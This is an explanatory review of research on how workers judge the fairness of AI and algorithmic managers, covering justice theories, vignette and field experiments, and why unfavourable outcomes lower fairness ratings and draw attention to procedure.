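# How People Judge AI Decision-Makers at Work: Fairness and Leadership After Favourable and Unfavourable Decisions

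## Algorithmic management and the meaning of perceived fairness

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as hiring, assigning tasks, and evaluating, rewarding, disciplining and dismissing workers. Those affected by a decision judge whether it was fair and whether the system is fit to manage people. Since the late 2010s, psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists have studied how these judgments form, mostly through experiments.

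In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber almost €825 million over decisions its software made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, reports that the software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, without human involvement. A driver without an account cannot take rides and earns nothing. The Dutch regulator also faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says it will appeal. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says it dropped the policies years ago and that drivers have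 human reviews and a way to appeal.

The regulator ruled on whether Uber broke the law. That is a separate question from whether the drivers deserved to be deactivated or thought the deactivations were fair. A driver who cheated may be sure that his deactivation was unfair, and one who lost his account through a data error may assume that it was justified. Perceived fairness is how fair a person says a decision or decision-maker was, usually on a scale from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 10. Computer scientists often use "fairness" to mean a measurable property of a system's output, such as whether it selects men and women at the same rate. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of more than twenty such formal definitions, some of which cannot hold at the same time. A system may satisfy several of them and still seem unfair to the people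 it makes decisions about.

### How common the software is

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term as any software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally did. A policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, divides the tools into those that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and lists fifteen uses in all.

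| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The OECD attributes these high numbers to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter if it uses a program to draw up shift schedules. More consequential uses are rarer. Across all the countries, 23% of firms had software to reward good performance and 14% had software to sanction poor performance, so firms have been more willing to automate rewards than sanctions. The fifteen uses do not include hiring or dismissal.

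The answers also come from managers, not the people the software rates. Even among managers whose firms use the tools, 28% reported that it was unclear who is accountable when a decision goes wrong, and 27% reported that they or others could not follow the software's logic.

Most experiments on fairness concern AI managers, a narrower subject than scheduling programs. An AI manager is an AI system, or something researchers present as one, that makes decisions about people at work.

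### Distributive, procedural and interactional justice

Research on fairness at work began with human bosses, and it established early that people judge more than the outcomes they receive. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of an outcome, such as a pay rise, a shift or a job, given what the person contributed. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how the decision-maker reached that outcome. Interactional justice is the respect, honesty and explanation that the person feels they received from the decision-maker. An employee who misses a promotion may accept that the better candidate won, think the selection method sound, and still resent learning the news from a form email.

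Like many researchers, Fisher and Howardson (2022) divide interactional justice into two kinds in *Held to a Higher Standard?*, a chapter on AI in human resources. Informational justice concerns the explanation people receive, and interpersonal justice concerns the respect they are shown. They doubt whether interpersonal justice fully applies to software, since it normally describes dealings between two people. But they also note early research in which chatbots met some of its criteria, such as politeness, particularly when the chatbots had humanlike features.

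Most researchers who study fair procedures work from six rules that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal published in 1980. An AI manager seems to do well on some and badly on others.

- Consistency: the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone and over time. This is the AI's best subject. In an experiment with German and American samples that Starke and colleagues review, participants rated algorithms higher on consistency and humans higher on personableness.
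- Absence of bias: the decision-maker has no self-interest in the result and no preconceptions about people. Software has no favourites and wants no promotion of its own, which looks like a pass. It can, however, pick up preconceptions from its data. Fisher and Howardson mention the selection algorithm at Amazon that marked female applicants as less qualified.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on correct information and informed opinion. Software can go through more records than any manager, but people suspect that it misses whatever the records leave out. Among the studies in which participants found human decisions fairer, Starke and colleagues identify this belief, that algorithms ignore context and qualitative information, as the main reason.
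- Correctability: someone can find a mistake and reverse it. An AI that decides alone seems to break this rule, although the fault lies with the organisation that provided no appeal.
- Representation: the process takes account of the views of those it affects. Software that scores a file without asking the worker anything seems to break this rule too, as do plenty of human managers.
- Ethicality: the procedure conforms to moral standards that the person judging it accepts. This one varies from person to person by definition. In interviews that Starke and colleagues describe, some people found the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data unfair, and others held that algorithms are impartial by nature.

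Leventhal gave the rules no fixed weights, so they can't be added up into an overall fairness score. People have reason to prefer the AI when they are thinking about favouritism, and a human they can phone when they are thinking about an error in their file. Which of these they think about may depend on the outcome, since people tend to look for flaws in the process after bad news.

### Favourable outcomes and fair ones

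Outcome favourability is whether a person got what they wanted, regardless of whether they deserved it. Suppose software awards a single bonus in a sales team. Ruth sold less than Omar, but the software mistakenly credits her with one of his accounts and gives her the bonus. The outcome is favourable for Ruth, but if she knows about the mistake, she may think the bonus is undeserved, and then her rating of distributive justice should be low. If Omar had received the bonus, the outcome would have been unfavourable for Ruth, but she could reasonably have called it fair.

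In practice, favourability and perceived fairness tend to go together. People who like a result find reasons why they earned it, and the outcome has a large effect on fairness ratings of every kind. Study design can make the two harder to separate. Researchers control favourability by writing "you got the promotion" or "you did not" into a scenario. If the scenario leaves out how well the imagined employee had worked, readers may assume that the employee deserved the promotion, so the refusal seems unjust as well as unwelcome. A low fairness rating after such a refusal may therefore reflect a judgement about merit rather than self-interested bias.

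### The standard experiment

Starke and colleagues searched for every empirical study of how fair people find algorithmic decisions. An earlier version of their review covered 39 studies, and the published version, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), covers 58. The 39 fall into four groups: how the algorithm's design affects perceived fairness, how the characteristics of the person judging affect it, how algorithms compare with human decision-makers, and what effects perceived unfairness has. At least 23 of the 39 used only American participants. Eleven dealt with criminal justice and seven with work, mainly hiring. Fourteen compared algorithms with humans, and some found that people saw algorithms as fairer while others found the opposite.

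*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. On average, people rated algorithmic decisions lower on justice, fairness and trust, and found the organisations that used them less attractive. The size of these differences depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. The averages don't show whether people judge AI equally harshly after favourable and unfavourable decisions, but experiments that vary the outcome can settle that.

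The typical experiment is a vignette study, in which people read a short scenario and imagine being the person affected. For example, they have applied for a promotion, the company holds data on their sales and attendance, and a decision has arrived. Researchers randomly assign each participant one of four versions, in which either a manager or an AI system promotes them or turns them down. The rest of the text is identical. In a more involving variant, participants carry out a real task and receive praise or criticism that the researchers have fixed in advance or assigned at random.

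Researchers often add a third factor, such as a face for the AI or an explanation of the decision. Another is competence information, meaning anything a person is told or shown about how able the decision-maker is.

Seven of the 39 studies measured perceived fairness with a single question, such as "how fair did you perceive the decision?", with five or seven possible answers. Sixteen adapted longer questionnaires from research on human bosses, such as Jason Colquitt's widely used one, whose procedural items closely follow Leventhal's rules and cover whether procedures were consistent, free of bias and open to appeal. Three inferred fairness from which of two algorithms people preferred. Starke and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for algorithmic decisions that covered several dimensions of fairness. They suggested building one on Leventhal's six rules, so that a low score would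 show whether people doubted, for example, the system's accuracy or its consistency. With a single question, one participant may answer with the outcome in mind and another with the procedure in mind, and researchers can't tell which from the score.

### Reading an interaction effect

Each cell in the table below holds an average fairness rating from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| | Favourable decision | Unfavourable decision |
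|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| AI manager | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The human leads by one point after good news, and the two are level after bad news. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the two gaps: (6.0 − 5.0) − (4.0 − 4.0) = 1.0. If the AI had scored 3.0 after the refusal, the human would have led by one point in both cases and the interaction would have been zero. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports something close to this constant gap. In four online studies, people in the role of job applicants rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by humans, with or without an algorithm's help, whether or not the outcome was favourable.

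Buffering, which reduces how much an unfavourable outcome harms people's judgement of the decision-maker, is also an interaction. For example, if evidence of competence raises the AI's rating after a refusal from 4.0 to 4.8 but leaves its rating after a promotion at 5.0, the evidence has buffered the refusal, because the gap between the two ratings has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2 points.

If the difference between AI and human is statistically significant after bad news but not after good news, it does not follow that the two differences differ. That requires a separate test of the interaction. With four groups of equal size, the uncertainty around the interaction (its standard error) is twice the uncertainty around the overall difference between AI and human, so a small experiment can easily miss a real interaction. The limits of the rating scale can also produce a spurious one. When nearly everyone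 who gets a promotion ticks 6 or 7, there is little room for the human manager to score higher than the AI, so the measured gap is smaller than the gap in people's actual judgements.

Many papers report the size of an effect as partial eta squared, the share of variance that a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. It equals the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the leftover variation between people in the same group. By convention, .01 is small and .06 is medium. If individual ratings in the table above have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical spread, then partial eta squared is .20 for the outcome, .027 for the choice between human and AI, and .027 for the interaction. With that spread, .01 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 points between two groups of equal size, and .06 to about 0.75 points.

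Such figures depend on how sharply the researchers made the conditions differ, as well as on how much weight people give to the outcome and the decision-maker. Winning or losing a promotion is about as stark a contrast as a scenario can offer, whereas replacing "your manager" with "an AI system" changes a few words. A milder disappointment would have lowered the figure for the outcome.

### What a change of label can and cannot show

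In most of these experiments, no AI made the decision. The researchers wrote the outcome into the scenario or drew it at random, and varied only the label on the decision-maker. Because the outcome and wording are identical and participants are randomly assigned a label, any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. The design can therefore show whether believing an AI decided changes how fair a decision seems, and whether that change depends on the news being good or bad. Comparing workers at firms with and without the software would give much weaker evidence, because such firms differ in many other ways.

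The label may carry more than one idea, though. "Your manager" suggests someone the reader has a history with and might be able to persuade, while "an AI system" suggests an impersonal channel as well as a different kind of judge. Readers' idea of AI has surely also changed since the first of these experiments, so participants in older and newer studies may have been picturing rather different systems.

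The design also cannot show how people react to what an AI really does. The imaginary system never makes the odd mistakes of a real one, and it is never more accurate than the manager. A scripted refusal is neither fair nor unfair unless the scenario gives grounds for judging it, so the ratings cannot show whether people noticed actual unfairness. Participants also lose nothing and have to guess how they would feel.

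The experiments also leave out the effect of time. Fisher and Howardson argue that trust in and commitment to a decision-maker develop over a fairly long period and many decisions. A participant who judges a single scenario is more like a job applicant, who encounters the system once, than an employee whom it rates every month. Starke and colleagues also point out that humans take part at some stage in most real decisions that involve an algorithm, so cases like Uber's, where software deactivated drivers entirely on its own, are not the usual arrangement. People may well judge such mixed decisions differently from the ones in the experiments, which either a human or an AI made alone.

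## How the outcome changes the fairness people see

People who get what they want tend to call the decision-maker fairer. Researchers have found this pattern with judges, with bosses and with AI managers in games. In experiments on AI decisions, it is usually the largest effect. Researchers have established its size fairly well but are still unsure what causes it.

### A favourable result against a biased algorithm

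Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an early test with people who had some reason to care about the result. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The site gives some workers a "Masters" qualification, which opens up better-paid tasks, but does not explain exactly how it chooses them. The researchers told participants that the site was testing a new algorithm for awarding the qualification. Each participant read a description of the algorithm, answered quiz questions about it until they got them all right, and said whether they expected to pass. They then entered their worker ID, supposedly so the algorithm could look up their record, and were told that they had passed or failed. The researchers had actually assigned the results at random. They analysed 579 responses,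 292 from people told they had passed and 287 from people told they had failed.

The description included a table of the algorithm's error rates. Half the participants saw rates of about 6% for every group. The other half saw rates of about 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and about 0.7% for white workers and 5.8% to 14.1% for workers in the other racial groups. Participants then rated statements such as "the process described is fair" from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers.

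A single result of their own affected participants' ratings more than evidence that the algorithm misjudged women four times as often as men. Failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), while seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Calculated from the paper's figures, partial eta squared is about .13 for the outcome, well above the conventional medium size, and .02 for the bias, which is small. How the organisation had built the algorithm, and whether staff reviewed its decisions, explained less than 1% of the variance.

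The comparison between outcome and bias was not quite even, though. Participants were told plainly whether they had passed, but the bias appeared in a table of percentages, which was easier to misread. More than half of the participants were men, whom the biased algorithm treated well. The table also did not show which way the errors went, so a high error rate for women could have meant undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. A blunter description of the discrimination might have made the algorithm seem less fair. The full-point effect of the outcome does not depend on this comparison, because chance decided who passed.

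### Ratings of the result and of the procedure

Wang and colleagues combined their questions into one score, so their results don't show which aspects of fairness people rate lower after an unfavourable decision. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked about distributive and procedural justice separately in *AI Resource Allocation*. Their 929 participants were adults in Germany, close to representative of the population in age, gender and education. Each imagined four situations in which an AI system allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment garden plots or kindergarten places. To make the situations feel real, the researchers told participants they were in a group with 40 others and showed a countdown while the others supposedly joined. Participants entered their preferences and then learned whether they had received their chosen option or a different one. Everyone got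 their choice in two of the four situations, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings after favourable and unfavourable decisions.

A favourable outcome raised ratings of distributive justice by 1.44 points and procedural justice by 0.83 points, on scales from 1 to 5. Trust in the AI rose by 0.65 points. As a share of the scale's range, the effect was 36% for distributive justice and 21% for procedural justice, compared with 17% in the Mechanical Turk study, where most questions were about the process.

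People are naturally happier with an outcome they asked for, but those who missed out also rated the procedure lower, even though it was the same in both cases. The AI asked the same questions and, as far as participants knew, weighed the answers in the same way. Neither a short explanation nor a long technical one made any difference, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable.

Participants also rated how "mechanical" or "human" they found each task. They judged the AI fairer on the more mechanical tasks, but only by about a tenth of a point for each standard deviation in this rating. The outcome affected ratings of distributive justice about 0.2 points less for work tasks than for kindergarten places. People may find it easier to accept that a colleague with the right experience got the task they wanted, but the researchers did not offer this explanation and saw no consistent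 pattern across the four situations.

All the participants knew that the allocation was hypothetical. Nobody was going to lose a garden plot.

### The same allocation by an AI or a lecturer

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied a decision with real but modest consequences, the allocation of presentation and project topics to 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. The students entered their preferences in an online tool, which used the same simple matching algorithm in every course, so the allocations were equally good whoever the students believed had made them. In some courses, chosen at random, the lecturer announced that an AI would decide and that the lecturer would have no say. In the others, the lecturer claimed to be allocating the topics personally and paused the class for two or three minutes to make this believable.

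On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the fairness of the allocation at 3.71 on average when they credited it to an AI and 3.78 when they credited it to the lecturer. An ordinary significance test would only show that this gap is too small to detect, so the researchers used Bayes factors to test whether the data supported there being no gap. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, so values below 1 count against an effect. The Bayes factor for the difference between AI and lecturer was 0.19, meaning the data were about five times as probable if the label made no difference. The Bayes factor for the interaction between the label and how favourable the outcome was came to 0.09, meaning the data were about eleven times as probable without an interaction. Students who were unhappy with their topic therefore did not seem to judge the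 AI more harshly than the lecturer.

Students' fairness ratings were closely linked to how favourable the outcome was, with a Bayes factor of about 5 × 10⁴². A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, but with only 329 students it could not be this large if the link were weak. The link held for every kind of justice the researchers measured, including how respectfully students felt treated.

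In this study, however, the researchers did not control the outcome. They asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been for them, in the same questionnaire as the fairness questions. Students who were already annoyed by the process may have rated their topic as unfavourable for that reason, so their view of the process may partly explain their rating of the outcome. The two experiments that assigned the outcome at random are better evidence that outcomes affect how fair people think a decision is.

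The finding of no difference between AI and lecturer also may not apply to the workplace. Five to one is moderate evidence, and it comes from a single university. The decision was routine, and a disappointing presentation topic affects a student for only a semester. The researchers suggest that the decision-maker might still matter when outcomes are very unfavourable. The meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues found lower average ratings for algorithms, which is compatible with this result because there too the gap depended on the kind of decision.

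### Choosing the algorithm and then rating it lower

Unlike the studies so far, Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024) gave participants a say in who decided, and the decision affected how much money they received. Of the 212 participants, almost all of them students, 192 first earned tokens by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros on a screen, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired them and showed them both players' earnings. A third party would decide, for each kind of token, whether to leave the earnings alone, split them evenly or give them all to one player. This resembles a manager dividing a bonus between colleagues who contributed different things.

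Each player could ask for a human or an algorithm to make the decision. The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people whom the researchers had surveyed about what would be fair. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm left them alone 76% of the time.

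Players chose the algorithm over a human in about 64% of cases, and fear of human bias does not seem to explain why. The researchers gave some human decision-makers a reason to play favourites by showing them which of two paintings each player liked better, a trivial detail known to make people favour those who share their taste. Players noticed the possible bias, which lowered their fairness ratings by about a third of a point, but the share who chose the algorithm hardly moved, from 63.3% to 63.9%. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to ask for the human, but those who had been luckier in the coin toss were not.

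Each player then saw six decisions and rated them on 7-point scales. Despite the earlier preference, players rated human decisions about 0.24 points fairer than the algorithm's, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference fell to 0.12 points and was no longer significant in a different analysis that added sessions where players couldn't choose the decision-maker. Losing tokens overall lowered the fairness rating by 0.90 points, nearly four times as much as having an algorithm decide.

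Inconsistency had a larger effect on ratings than either the loss or the decision-maker. When a decision followed no consistent principle, the rating fell by 1.38 points. Players accepted decisions that fit some recognisable ideal of fairness, such as an equal split of everything or no redistribution at all, even if they would have decided differently themselves. They objected when the decision-maker took away tokens that someone had worked for but left the coin-toss winnings where they were. Because the algorithm decided on each kind of token separately, about 13% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of the human ones. The 0.24-point gap remains after accounting for this, but Chugunova and Luhan expect that an algorithm with more consistent principles would be better received.

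This complicates the idea that people care only about what they get. The players could see what each side had earned, how they had earned it and what the decision-maker did with the earnings. The Mechanical Turk workers and the German adults learned little more than their own result, which may explain why it affected their ratings so much.

### Why a good result might seem fair

Self-interest is the simplest explanation. People approve of a system that pays them and resent one that does not, and calling a system fair sounds more respectable than saying it benefits them. *Ruled by robots* (2022), the earlier version of the redistribution study, tested this. Players knew that a token was worth between 1 and 6 cents but not its exact value, which differed between the three kinds of token. They rated the decision before and after learning the values. The more money the decision turned out to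 bring them, the more they raised their fairness rating, although the decision had not changed and the decision-maker had not known the values either. Satisfaction ratings rose more than twice as much as fairness ratings for the same money, so players distinguished between the two to some extent.

The test is imperfect because the kinds of token had different values, so a division that looked even in tokens could be lopsided in euros. Some players may therefore have changed their minds about the division and not just about their own winnings.

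Another possibility is that people really believe they deserved the good result. Equity theory, a classic account of distributive justice, holds that people compare what they get out with what they put in, and then compare this ratio with other people's. An allocation seems fair when

O(self) / I(self) = O(other) / I(other)

where O is the outcome and I is the input, such as hours, skill or sales. If Omar sells €60,000 worth of goods and gets a bonus of €600, then Ruth, who sold €40,000 worth, should get €400. On this account, favourable outcomes seem fair because most people overestimate their own input. Of the 579 Mechanical Turk workers, 426 expected to get a qualification that the site reserves for an elite. When these people failed, they had reason, by their own lights, to think that the algorithm had made a mistake. Their low ratings may have been sincere judgements of merit that rested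 on too high an opinion of themselves.

Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Even workers who had expected to fail rated the algorithm as less fair when they failed than when they passed. But they may have expected to fail because they distrusted the algorithm, not because they thought they deserved to. The data give this some support, since people who expected to pass rated the algorithm about 0.66 points fairer whatever their result. Equity theory is harder to support for people who get too much, because it predicts that they will find this unfair. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of hotel workers in which those who received more than they thought they deserved were the most engaged and the least burnt out, which doesn't suggest that they felt guilty.

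The remaining explanation is that people work backwards from the result to the quality of the decision. When the decision-maker could not have known the result, psychologists call this mistake outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions or gambles with money. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when things had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of these studies with 692 participants instead of the original 20 and found the bias again. The undergraduates had nothing to gain or lose from the decisions they judged, so self-interest can't explain their ratings.

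Some inferences of this kind are justified. Someone who knows little about an AI manager but a lot about their own work can reasonably treat a bad rating as evidence that the system is inaccurate. If an AI asks for your preferred shift and assigns you another, you have a reason to doubt that it matches people to shifts well, but a weak one, since even the best possible allocation will disappoint some people. In the experiments on AI decisions, participants usually know so little about the system that reasonable inference and outcome bias look the same.

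If people infer quality from the result, good evidence of an AI's competence should soften their reaction to a refusal, but it should do little if they are simply unhappy to lose the money. If they overrate their own work, it would help more to show them how it compares with their colleagues' work.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to independently vary what people gain, what they deserve and who is judging. Suppose two workers do the same task and see both scores. An AI manager then divides 100 points between them under a published rule that points should be proportional to scores. In some pairs it follows the rule, and in others the researchers make it give one worker 20 points too many. A public draw then sets the value of every point at either 1 cent or 5 cents. The workers rate how fair the AI was, and so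 does an observer who sees everything but receives a flat fee. Because everyone can check the division against the rule, nobody has to guess the AI's accuracy from their own result.

| If this drives the ratings | Worker who gets 20 points too many, compared with a correct division | Worker whose points turn out to be worth more | Observer who sees that the points are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
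| Self-interest | Rates the AI fairer | Rates the AI fairer | No change |
| Belief about what one deserves (equity) | Rates the AI less fair | No change | No change |
| Outcome bias | No clear prediction | Rates the AI fairer | Rates the AI fairer |

The extra points separate the effects of self-interest and equity. The observer's judgments reveal outcome bias because the observer has no stake in the draw. The draw changes every point's value by the same amount, so the ratios in the equity formula stay equal. Most people's judgments probably reflect all three, and the experiment would measure how much each contributes.

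Chugunova and Luhan's redistribution experiment already has most of the features needed for this test: visible earnings, recognisable principles of fairness and token values that stay secret until after the decision. It would also need the same value for every token, so that announcing the value could not change the division in euros, and a group of onlookers with no money at stake.

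## Why an unfavourable decision draws attention to the process

The outcome of a decision can raise or lower fairness ratings, and it can also change how much people care about everything else they know about the decision, including the procedure and who was in charge. Psychologists noticed this in mock trials and workplaces long before AI managers existed, and researchers who study AI have mostly borrowed their explanations.

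### Control over the process

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people react to different ways of settling disputes. They distinguished two kinds of control that a procedure can give the people it affects. *What is procedural justice*, an article on how citizens judge legal procedures, defines process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. A worker who can send in an account of her year before her annual rating has process control. If the rating needs her agreement, she has decision control too. A worker whom software rates from its own logs alone has neither.

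Thibaut and Walker found that procedures affected how people felt about the outcome and about those responsible for it. People who think a procedure was fair tend to be more content with the result, even when it goes against them. This is called the fair process effect. Thibaut and Walker thought the reason was self-interest, since people who have a say can expect to do better in the long run.

Missing information may also draw attention to the process. To judge a bonus by the equity formula, Ruth has to know what Omar received and what he sold, and often she knows neither. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) found in *How do I judge my outcome* that people without this kind of information relied more on the procedure to judge whether their share was fair.

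### The pattern in 45 samples

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, collected results from 45 samples in which researchers had looked at outcomes and procedures together. The participants included litigants, job applicants, employees whose firm had banned smoking, and authors whose papers a journal had rejected. A fair procedure usually made a large difference to people with a bad outcome and little or no difference to people with a good one. The outcome therefore mattered less to people who thought the procedure was fair.

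In one of these studies, a mock trial, LaTour (1978) had 99 male students play the president of a company. In the fair version, two lawyers chosen by the participants argued the opposing sides. In the unfair version, a single lawyer chosen by the court represented both. On one 9-point measure, students with the shared lawyer averaged 8.83 if they won and 1.45 if they lost. The fair version raised the losers' ratings, but the winners' ratings were already too close to the maximum to rise much.

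The same thing happened when people had more at stake. Schaubroeck and colleagues studied 173 employees of a factory a year into a pay freeze. About half had attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze to everyone alike. Hardship and trust were unrelated among those who attended, but among the others, the people hurt most by the freeze trusted the company least. Brockner and colleagues found the same pattern in surveys about layoffs (*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors*, 1994). They questioned 218 people queuing for unemployment benefits, 150 bank employees who had kept their jobs and 147 factory workers who were about to leave. In all three groups, people with worse outcomes reacted worse only if they thought the procedure was unfair.

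The review is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it gives little information about the size of the effect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not average the effects, because the measures ranged from organisational commitment to theft. Their main table lists only studies with a significant interaction on at least one important measure, a standard that a study with many measures can easily meet. Treviño's study of 79 employees disciplined by their supervisors tested 18 interactions and found five that were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also name several studies that found no interaction and three in which some results went the other way.

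### Fairness as a substitute for trust

Fairness heuristic theory, which Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed, starts from what Lind calls the fundamental social dilemma. People who put effort into an organisation and accept its authority can gain an income and a sense of belonging, but those in charge may exploit or reject them. *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) explains how people deal with this dilemma according to the theory. Employees seldom know enough to tell whether a boss is trustworthy, so they go by what they can see, such as whether the boss listens to them. They quickly form an overall impression of fairness and use it to interpret later events. The information they receive first has the most influence.

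Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1995) tested whether it matters if people learn about a procedure before or after its result. Dutch students either imagined applying for a coveted job or took an estimation test, and learned whether they had succeeded and how accurate the assessment was. When they read about its accuracy before the result, it had a large effect on those who failed and a smaller one on those who succeeded. When they read about it afterwards, it affected only those who failed. Researchers studying AI managers may therefore get different results depending on whether they describe the system before or after the decision.

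The theory does not fully explain why the procedure should matter more after bad news, since an employee needs to know whether to trust the boss after a pay rise too. *For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024), which applies the theory to AI, also assumes that people examine the decision-maker when they don't get what they want, but rarely look further when they do.

### Deciding whom to blame

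Fairness theory, which Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano proposed, is about blame. In their view, people call a decision unjust only after comparing it with what might have happened instead. Suppose Ruth's employer passes her over for promotion. She has three questions to ask:

- Would she have been better off if things had gone differently? The more easily she can picture herself in the new job, the more the refusal hurts.
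- Could the decision-maker have acted differently? If the firm had abolished the post, nobody had a choice.
- Should the decision-maker have acted differently? Ruth must think that the decision broke some moral rule, for example because the manager promoted a friend.

She sees the refusal as unjust only if she answers yes to all three questions. If she had got the promotion, she would have stopped at the first question because there would have been no harm to explain. After the refusal, she goes on to the second and third, and to answer those she needs to know about the procedure.

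In *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*, Brockner, Fishman and colleagues tested whether blame explains the link between an authority's procedural fairness and people's reactions to bad outcomes. In two of their three studies, the degree to which employees held the authority responsible statistically accounted for that link.

People who can't blame the authority may blame themselves. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, asked 276 police officers to recall a recent encounter with another officer. Among those who rated the colleague's fairness one standard deviation above average, each extra point of outcome favourability went with about 0.16 points more self-esteem on a 9-point scale. Among those who rated it one standard deviation below average,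 the increase was about 0.02 points. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's regression.) The effect is small, but it reverses the usual pattern, in which outcomes matter less when the procedure is fair. An employer that improves its procedures may therefore keep the trust of the people it turns down but leave them thinking less of themselves.

### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome information

In their 1992 paper *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people treat unwelcome conclusions. In one experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to the website Decision Science News, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something good to say. In two other experiments, participants took what they thought was a medical test. Those with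 a bad result took longer to accept that the test was complete, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate.

Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that seem reasonable.

These findings lead to two conflicting predictions about someone who misses a promotion. She should look harder at the procedure, and so give a sound one more credit than a promoted colleague who never checked it would. But the participants with bad medical results also trusted the test less, so she may dismiss evidence that the decision-maker is competent because she dislikes what it implies about her. If people mostly discount such evidence, it will help less after bad news than after good news. Kunda's limit suggests that concrete evidence, such as a record of past decisions that anyone can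 check, is harder to dismiss than vague assurances.

### The prediction as a formula

Apart from this complication, the theories share a prediction, which fits in one line:

J = b0 + b1·O + b2·C + b3·O·C

J is a person's judgement of the decision or the decision-maker. O is 1 if the outcome was favourable and 0 if it was not. C is 1 if the person received a cue about the procedure or the decision-maker and 0 if not. The cue changes J by b2 after an unfavourable outcome, when the last term is zero, and by b2 + b3 after a favourable one. If people attend less to the cue after a favourable outcome, b3 is negative.

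This invented example uses a scale from 0 to 10, with b0 = 4, b1 = 3, b2 = 1 and b3 = −0.8. The cue is a note that the decision-maker's past ratings were accurate.

| | No note (C = 0) | Note (C = 1) | Value of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (O = 0) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Promoted (O = 1) | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

The note raises the rating by 1 point after a refusal and by 0.2 points after a promotion. Equivalently, a refusal lowers the decision-maker's rating by 3 points without the note and by 2.2 points with it, which is buffering. Both readings come from the same b3, so the table can't show whether bad news made people care more about the note or the note made them care less about the bad news.

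The sign of b3 also depends on how researchers code the cue. If C = 1 marks something people dislike, such as a careless procedure, b2 is negative. Paying less attention after good news would then move the cue's effect closer to zero, making b3 positive. This matters when C = 1 means the decision-maker is an AI and C = 0 means it is a human, because researchers can't predict the sign of b3 until they know which one people prefer after bad news.

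To estimate b3, a study needs people with good outcomes as well as bad ones. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, measured theft in factories during a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose where pay fell, but less where managers had explained the cut thoroughly and sensitively. This is good evidence for b2, and unusually it is based on behaviour rather than self-reports. But everyone who received an explanation had lost pay, so the study can't show whether explaining a pay rise would have mattered as much.

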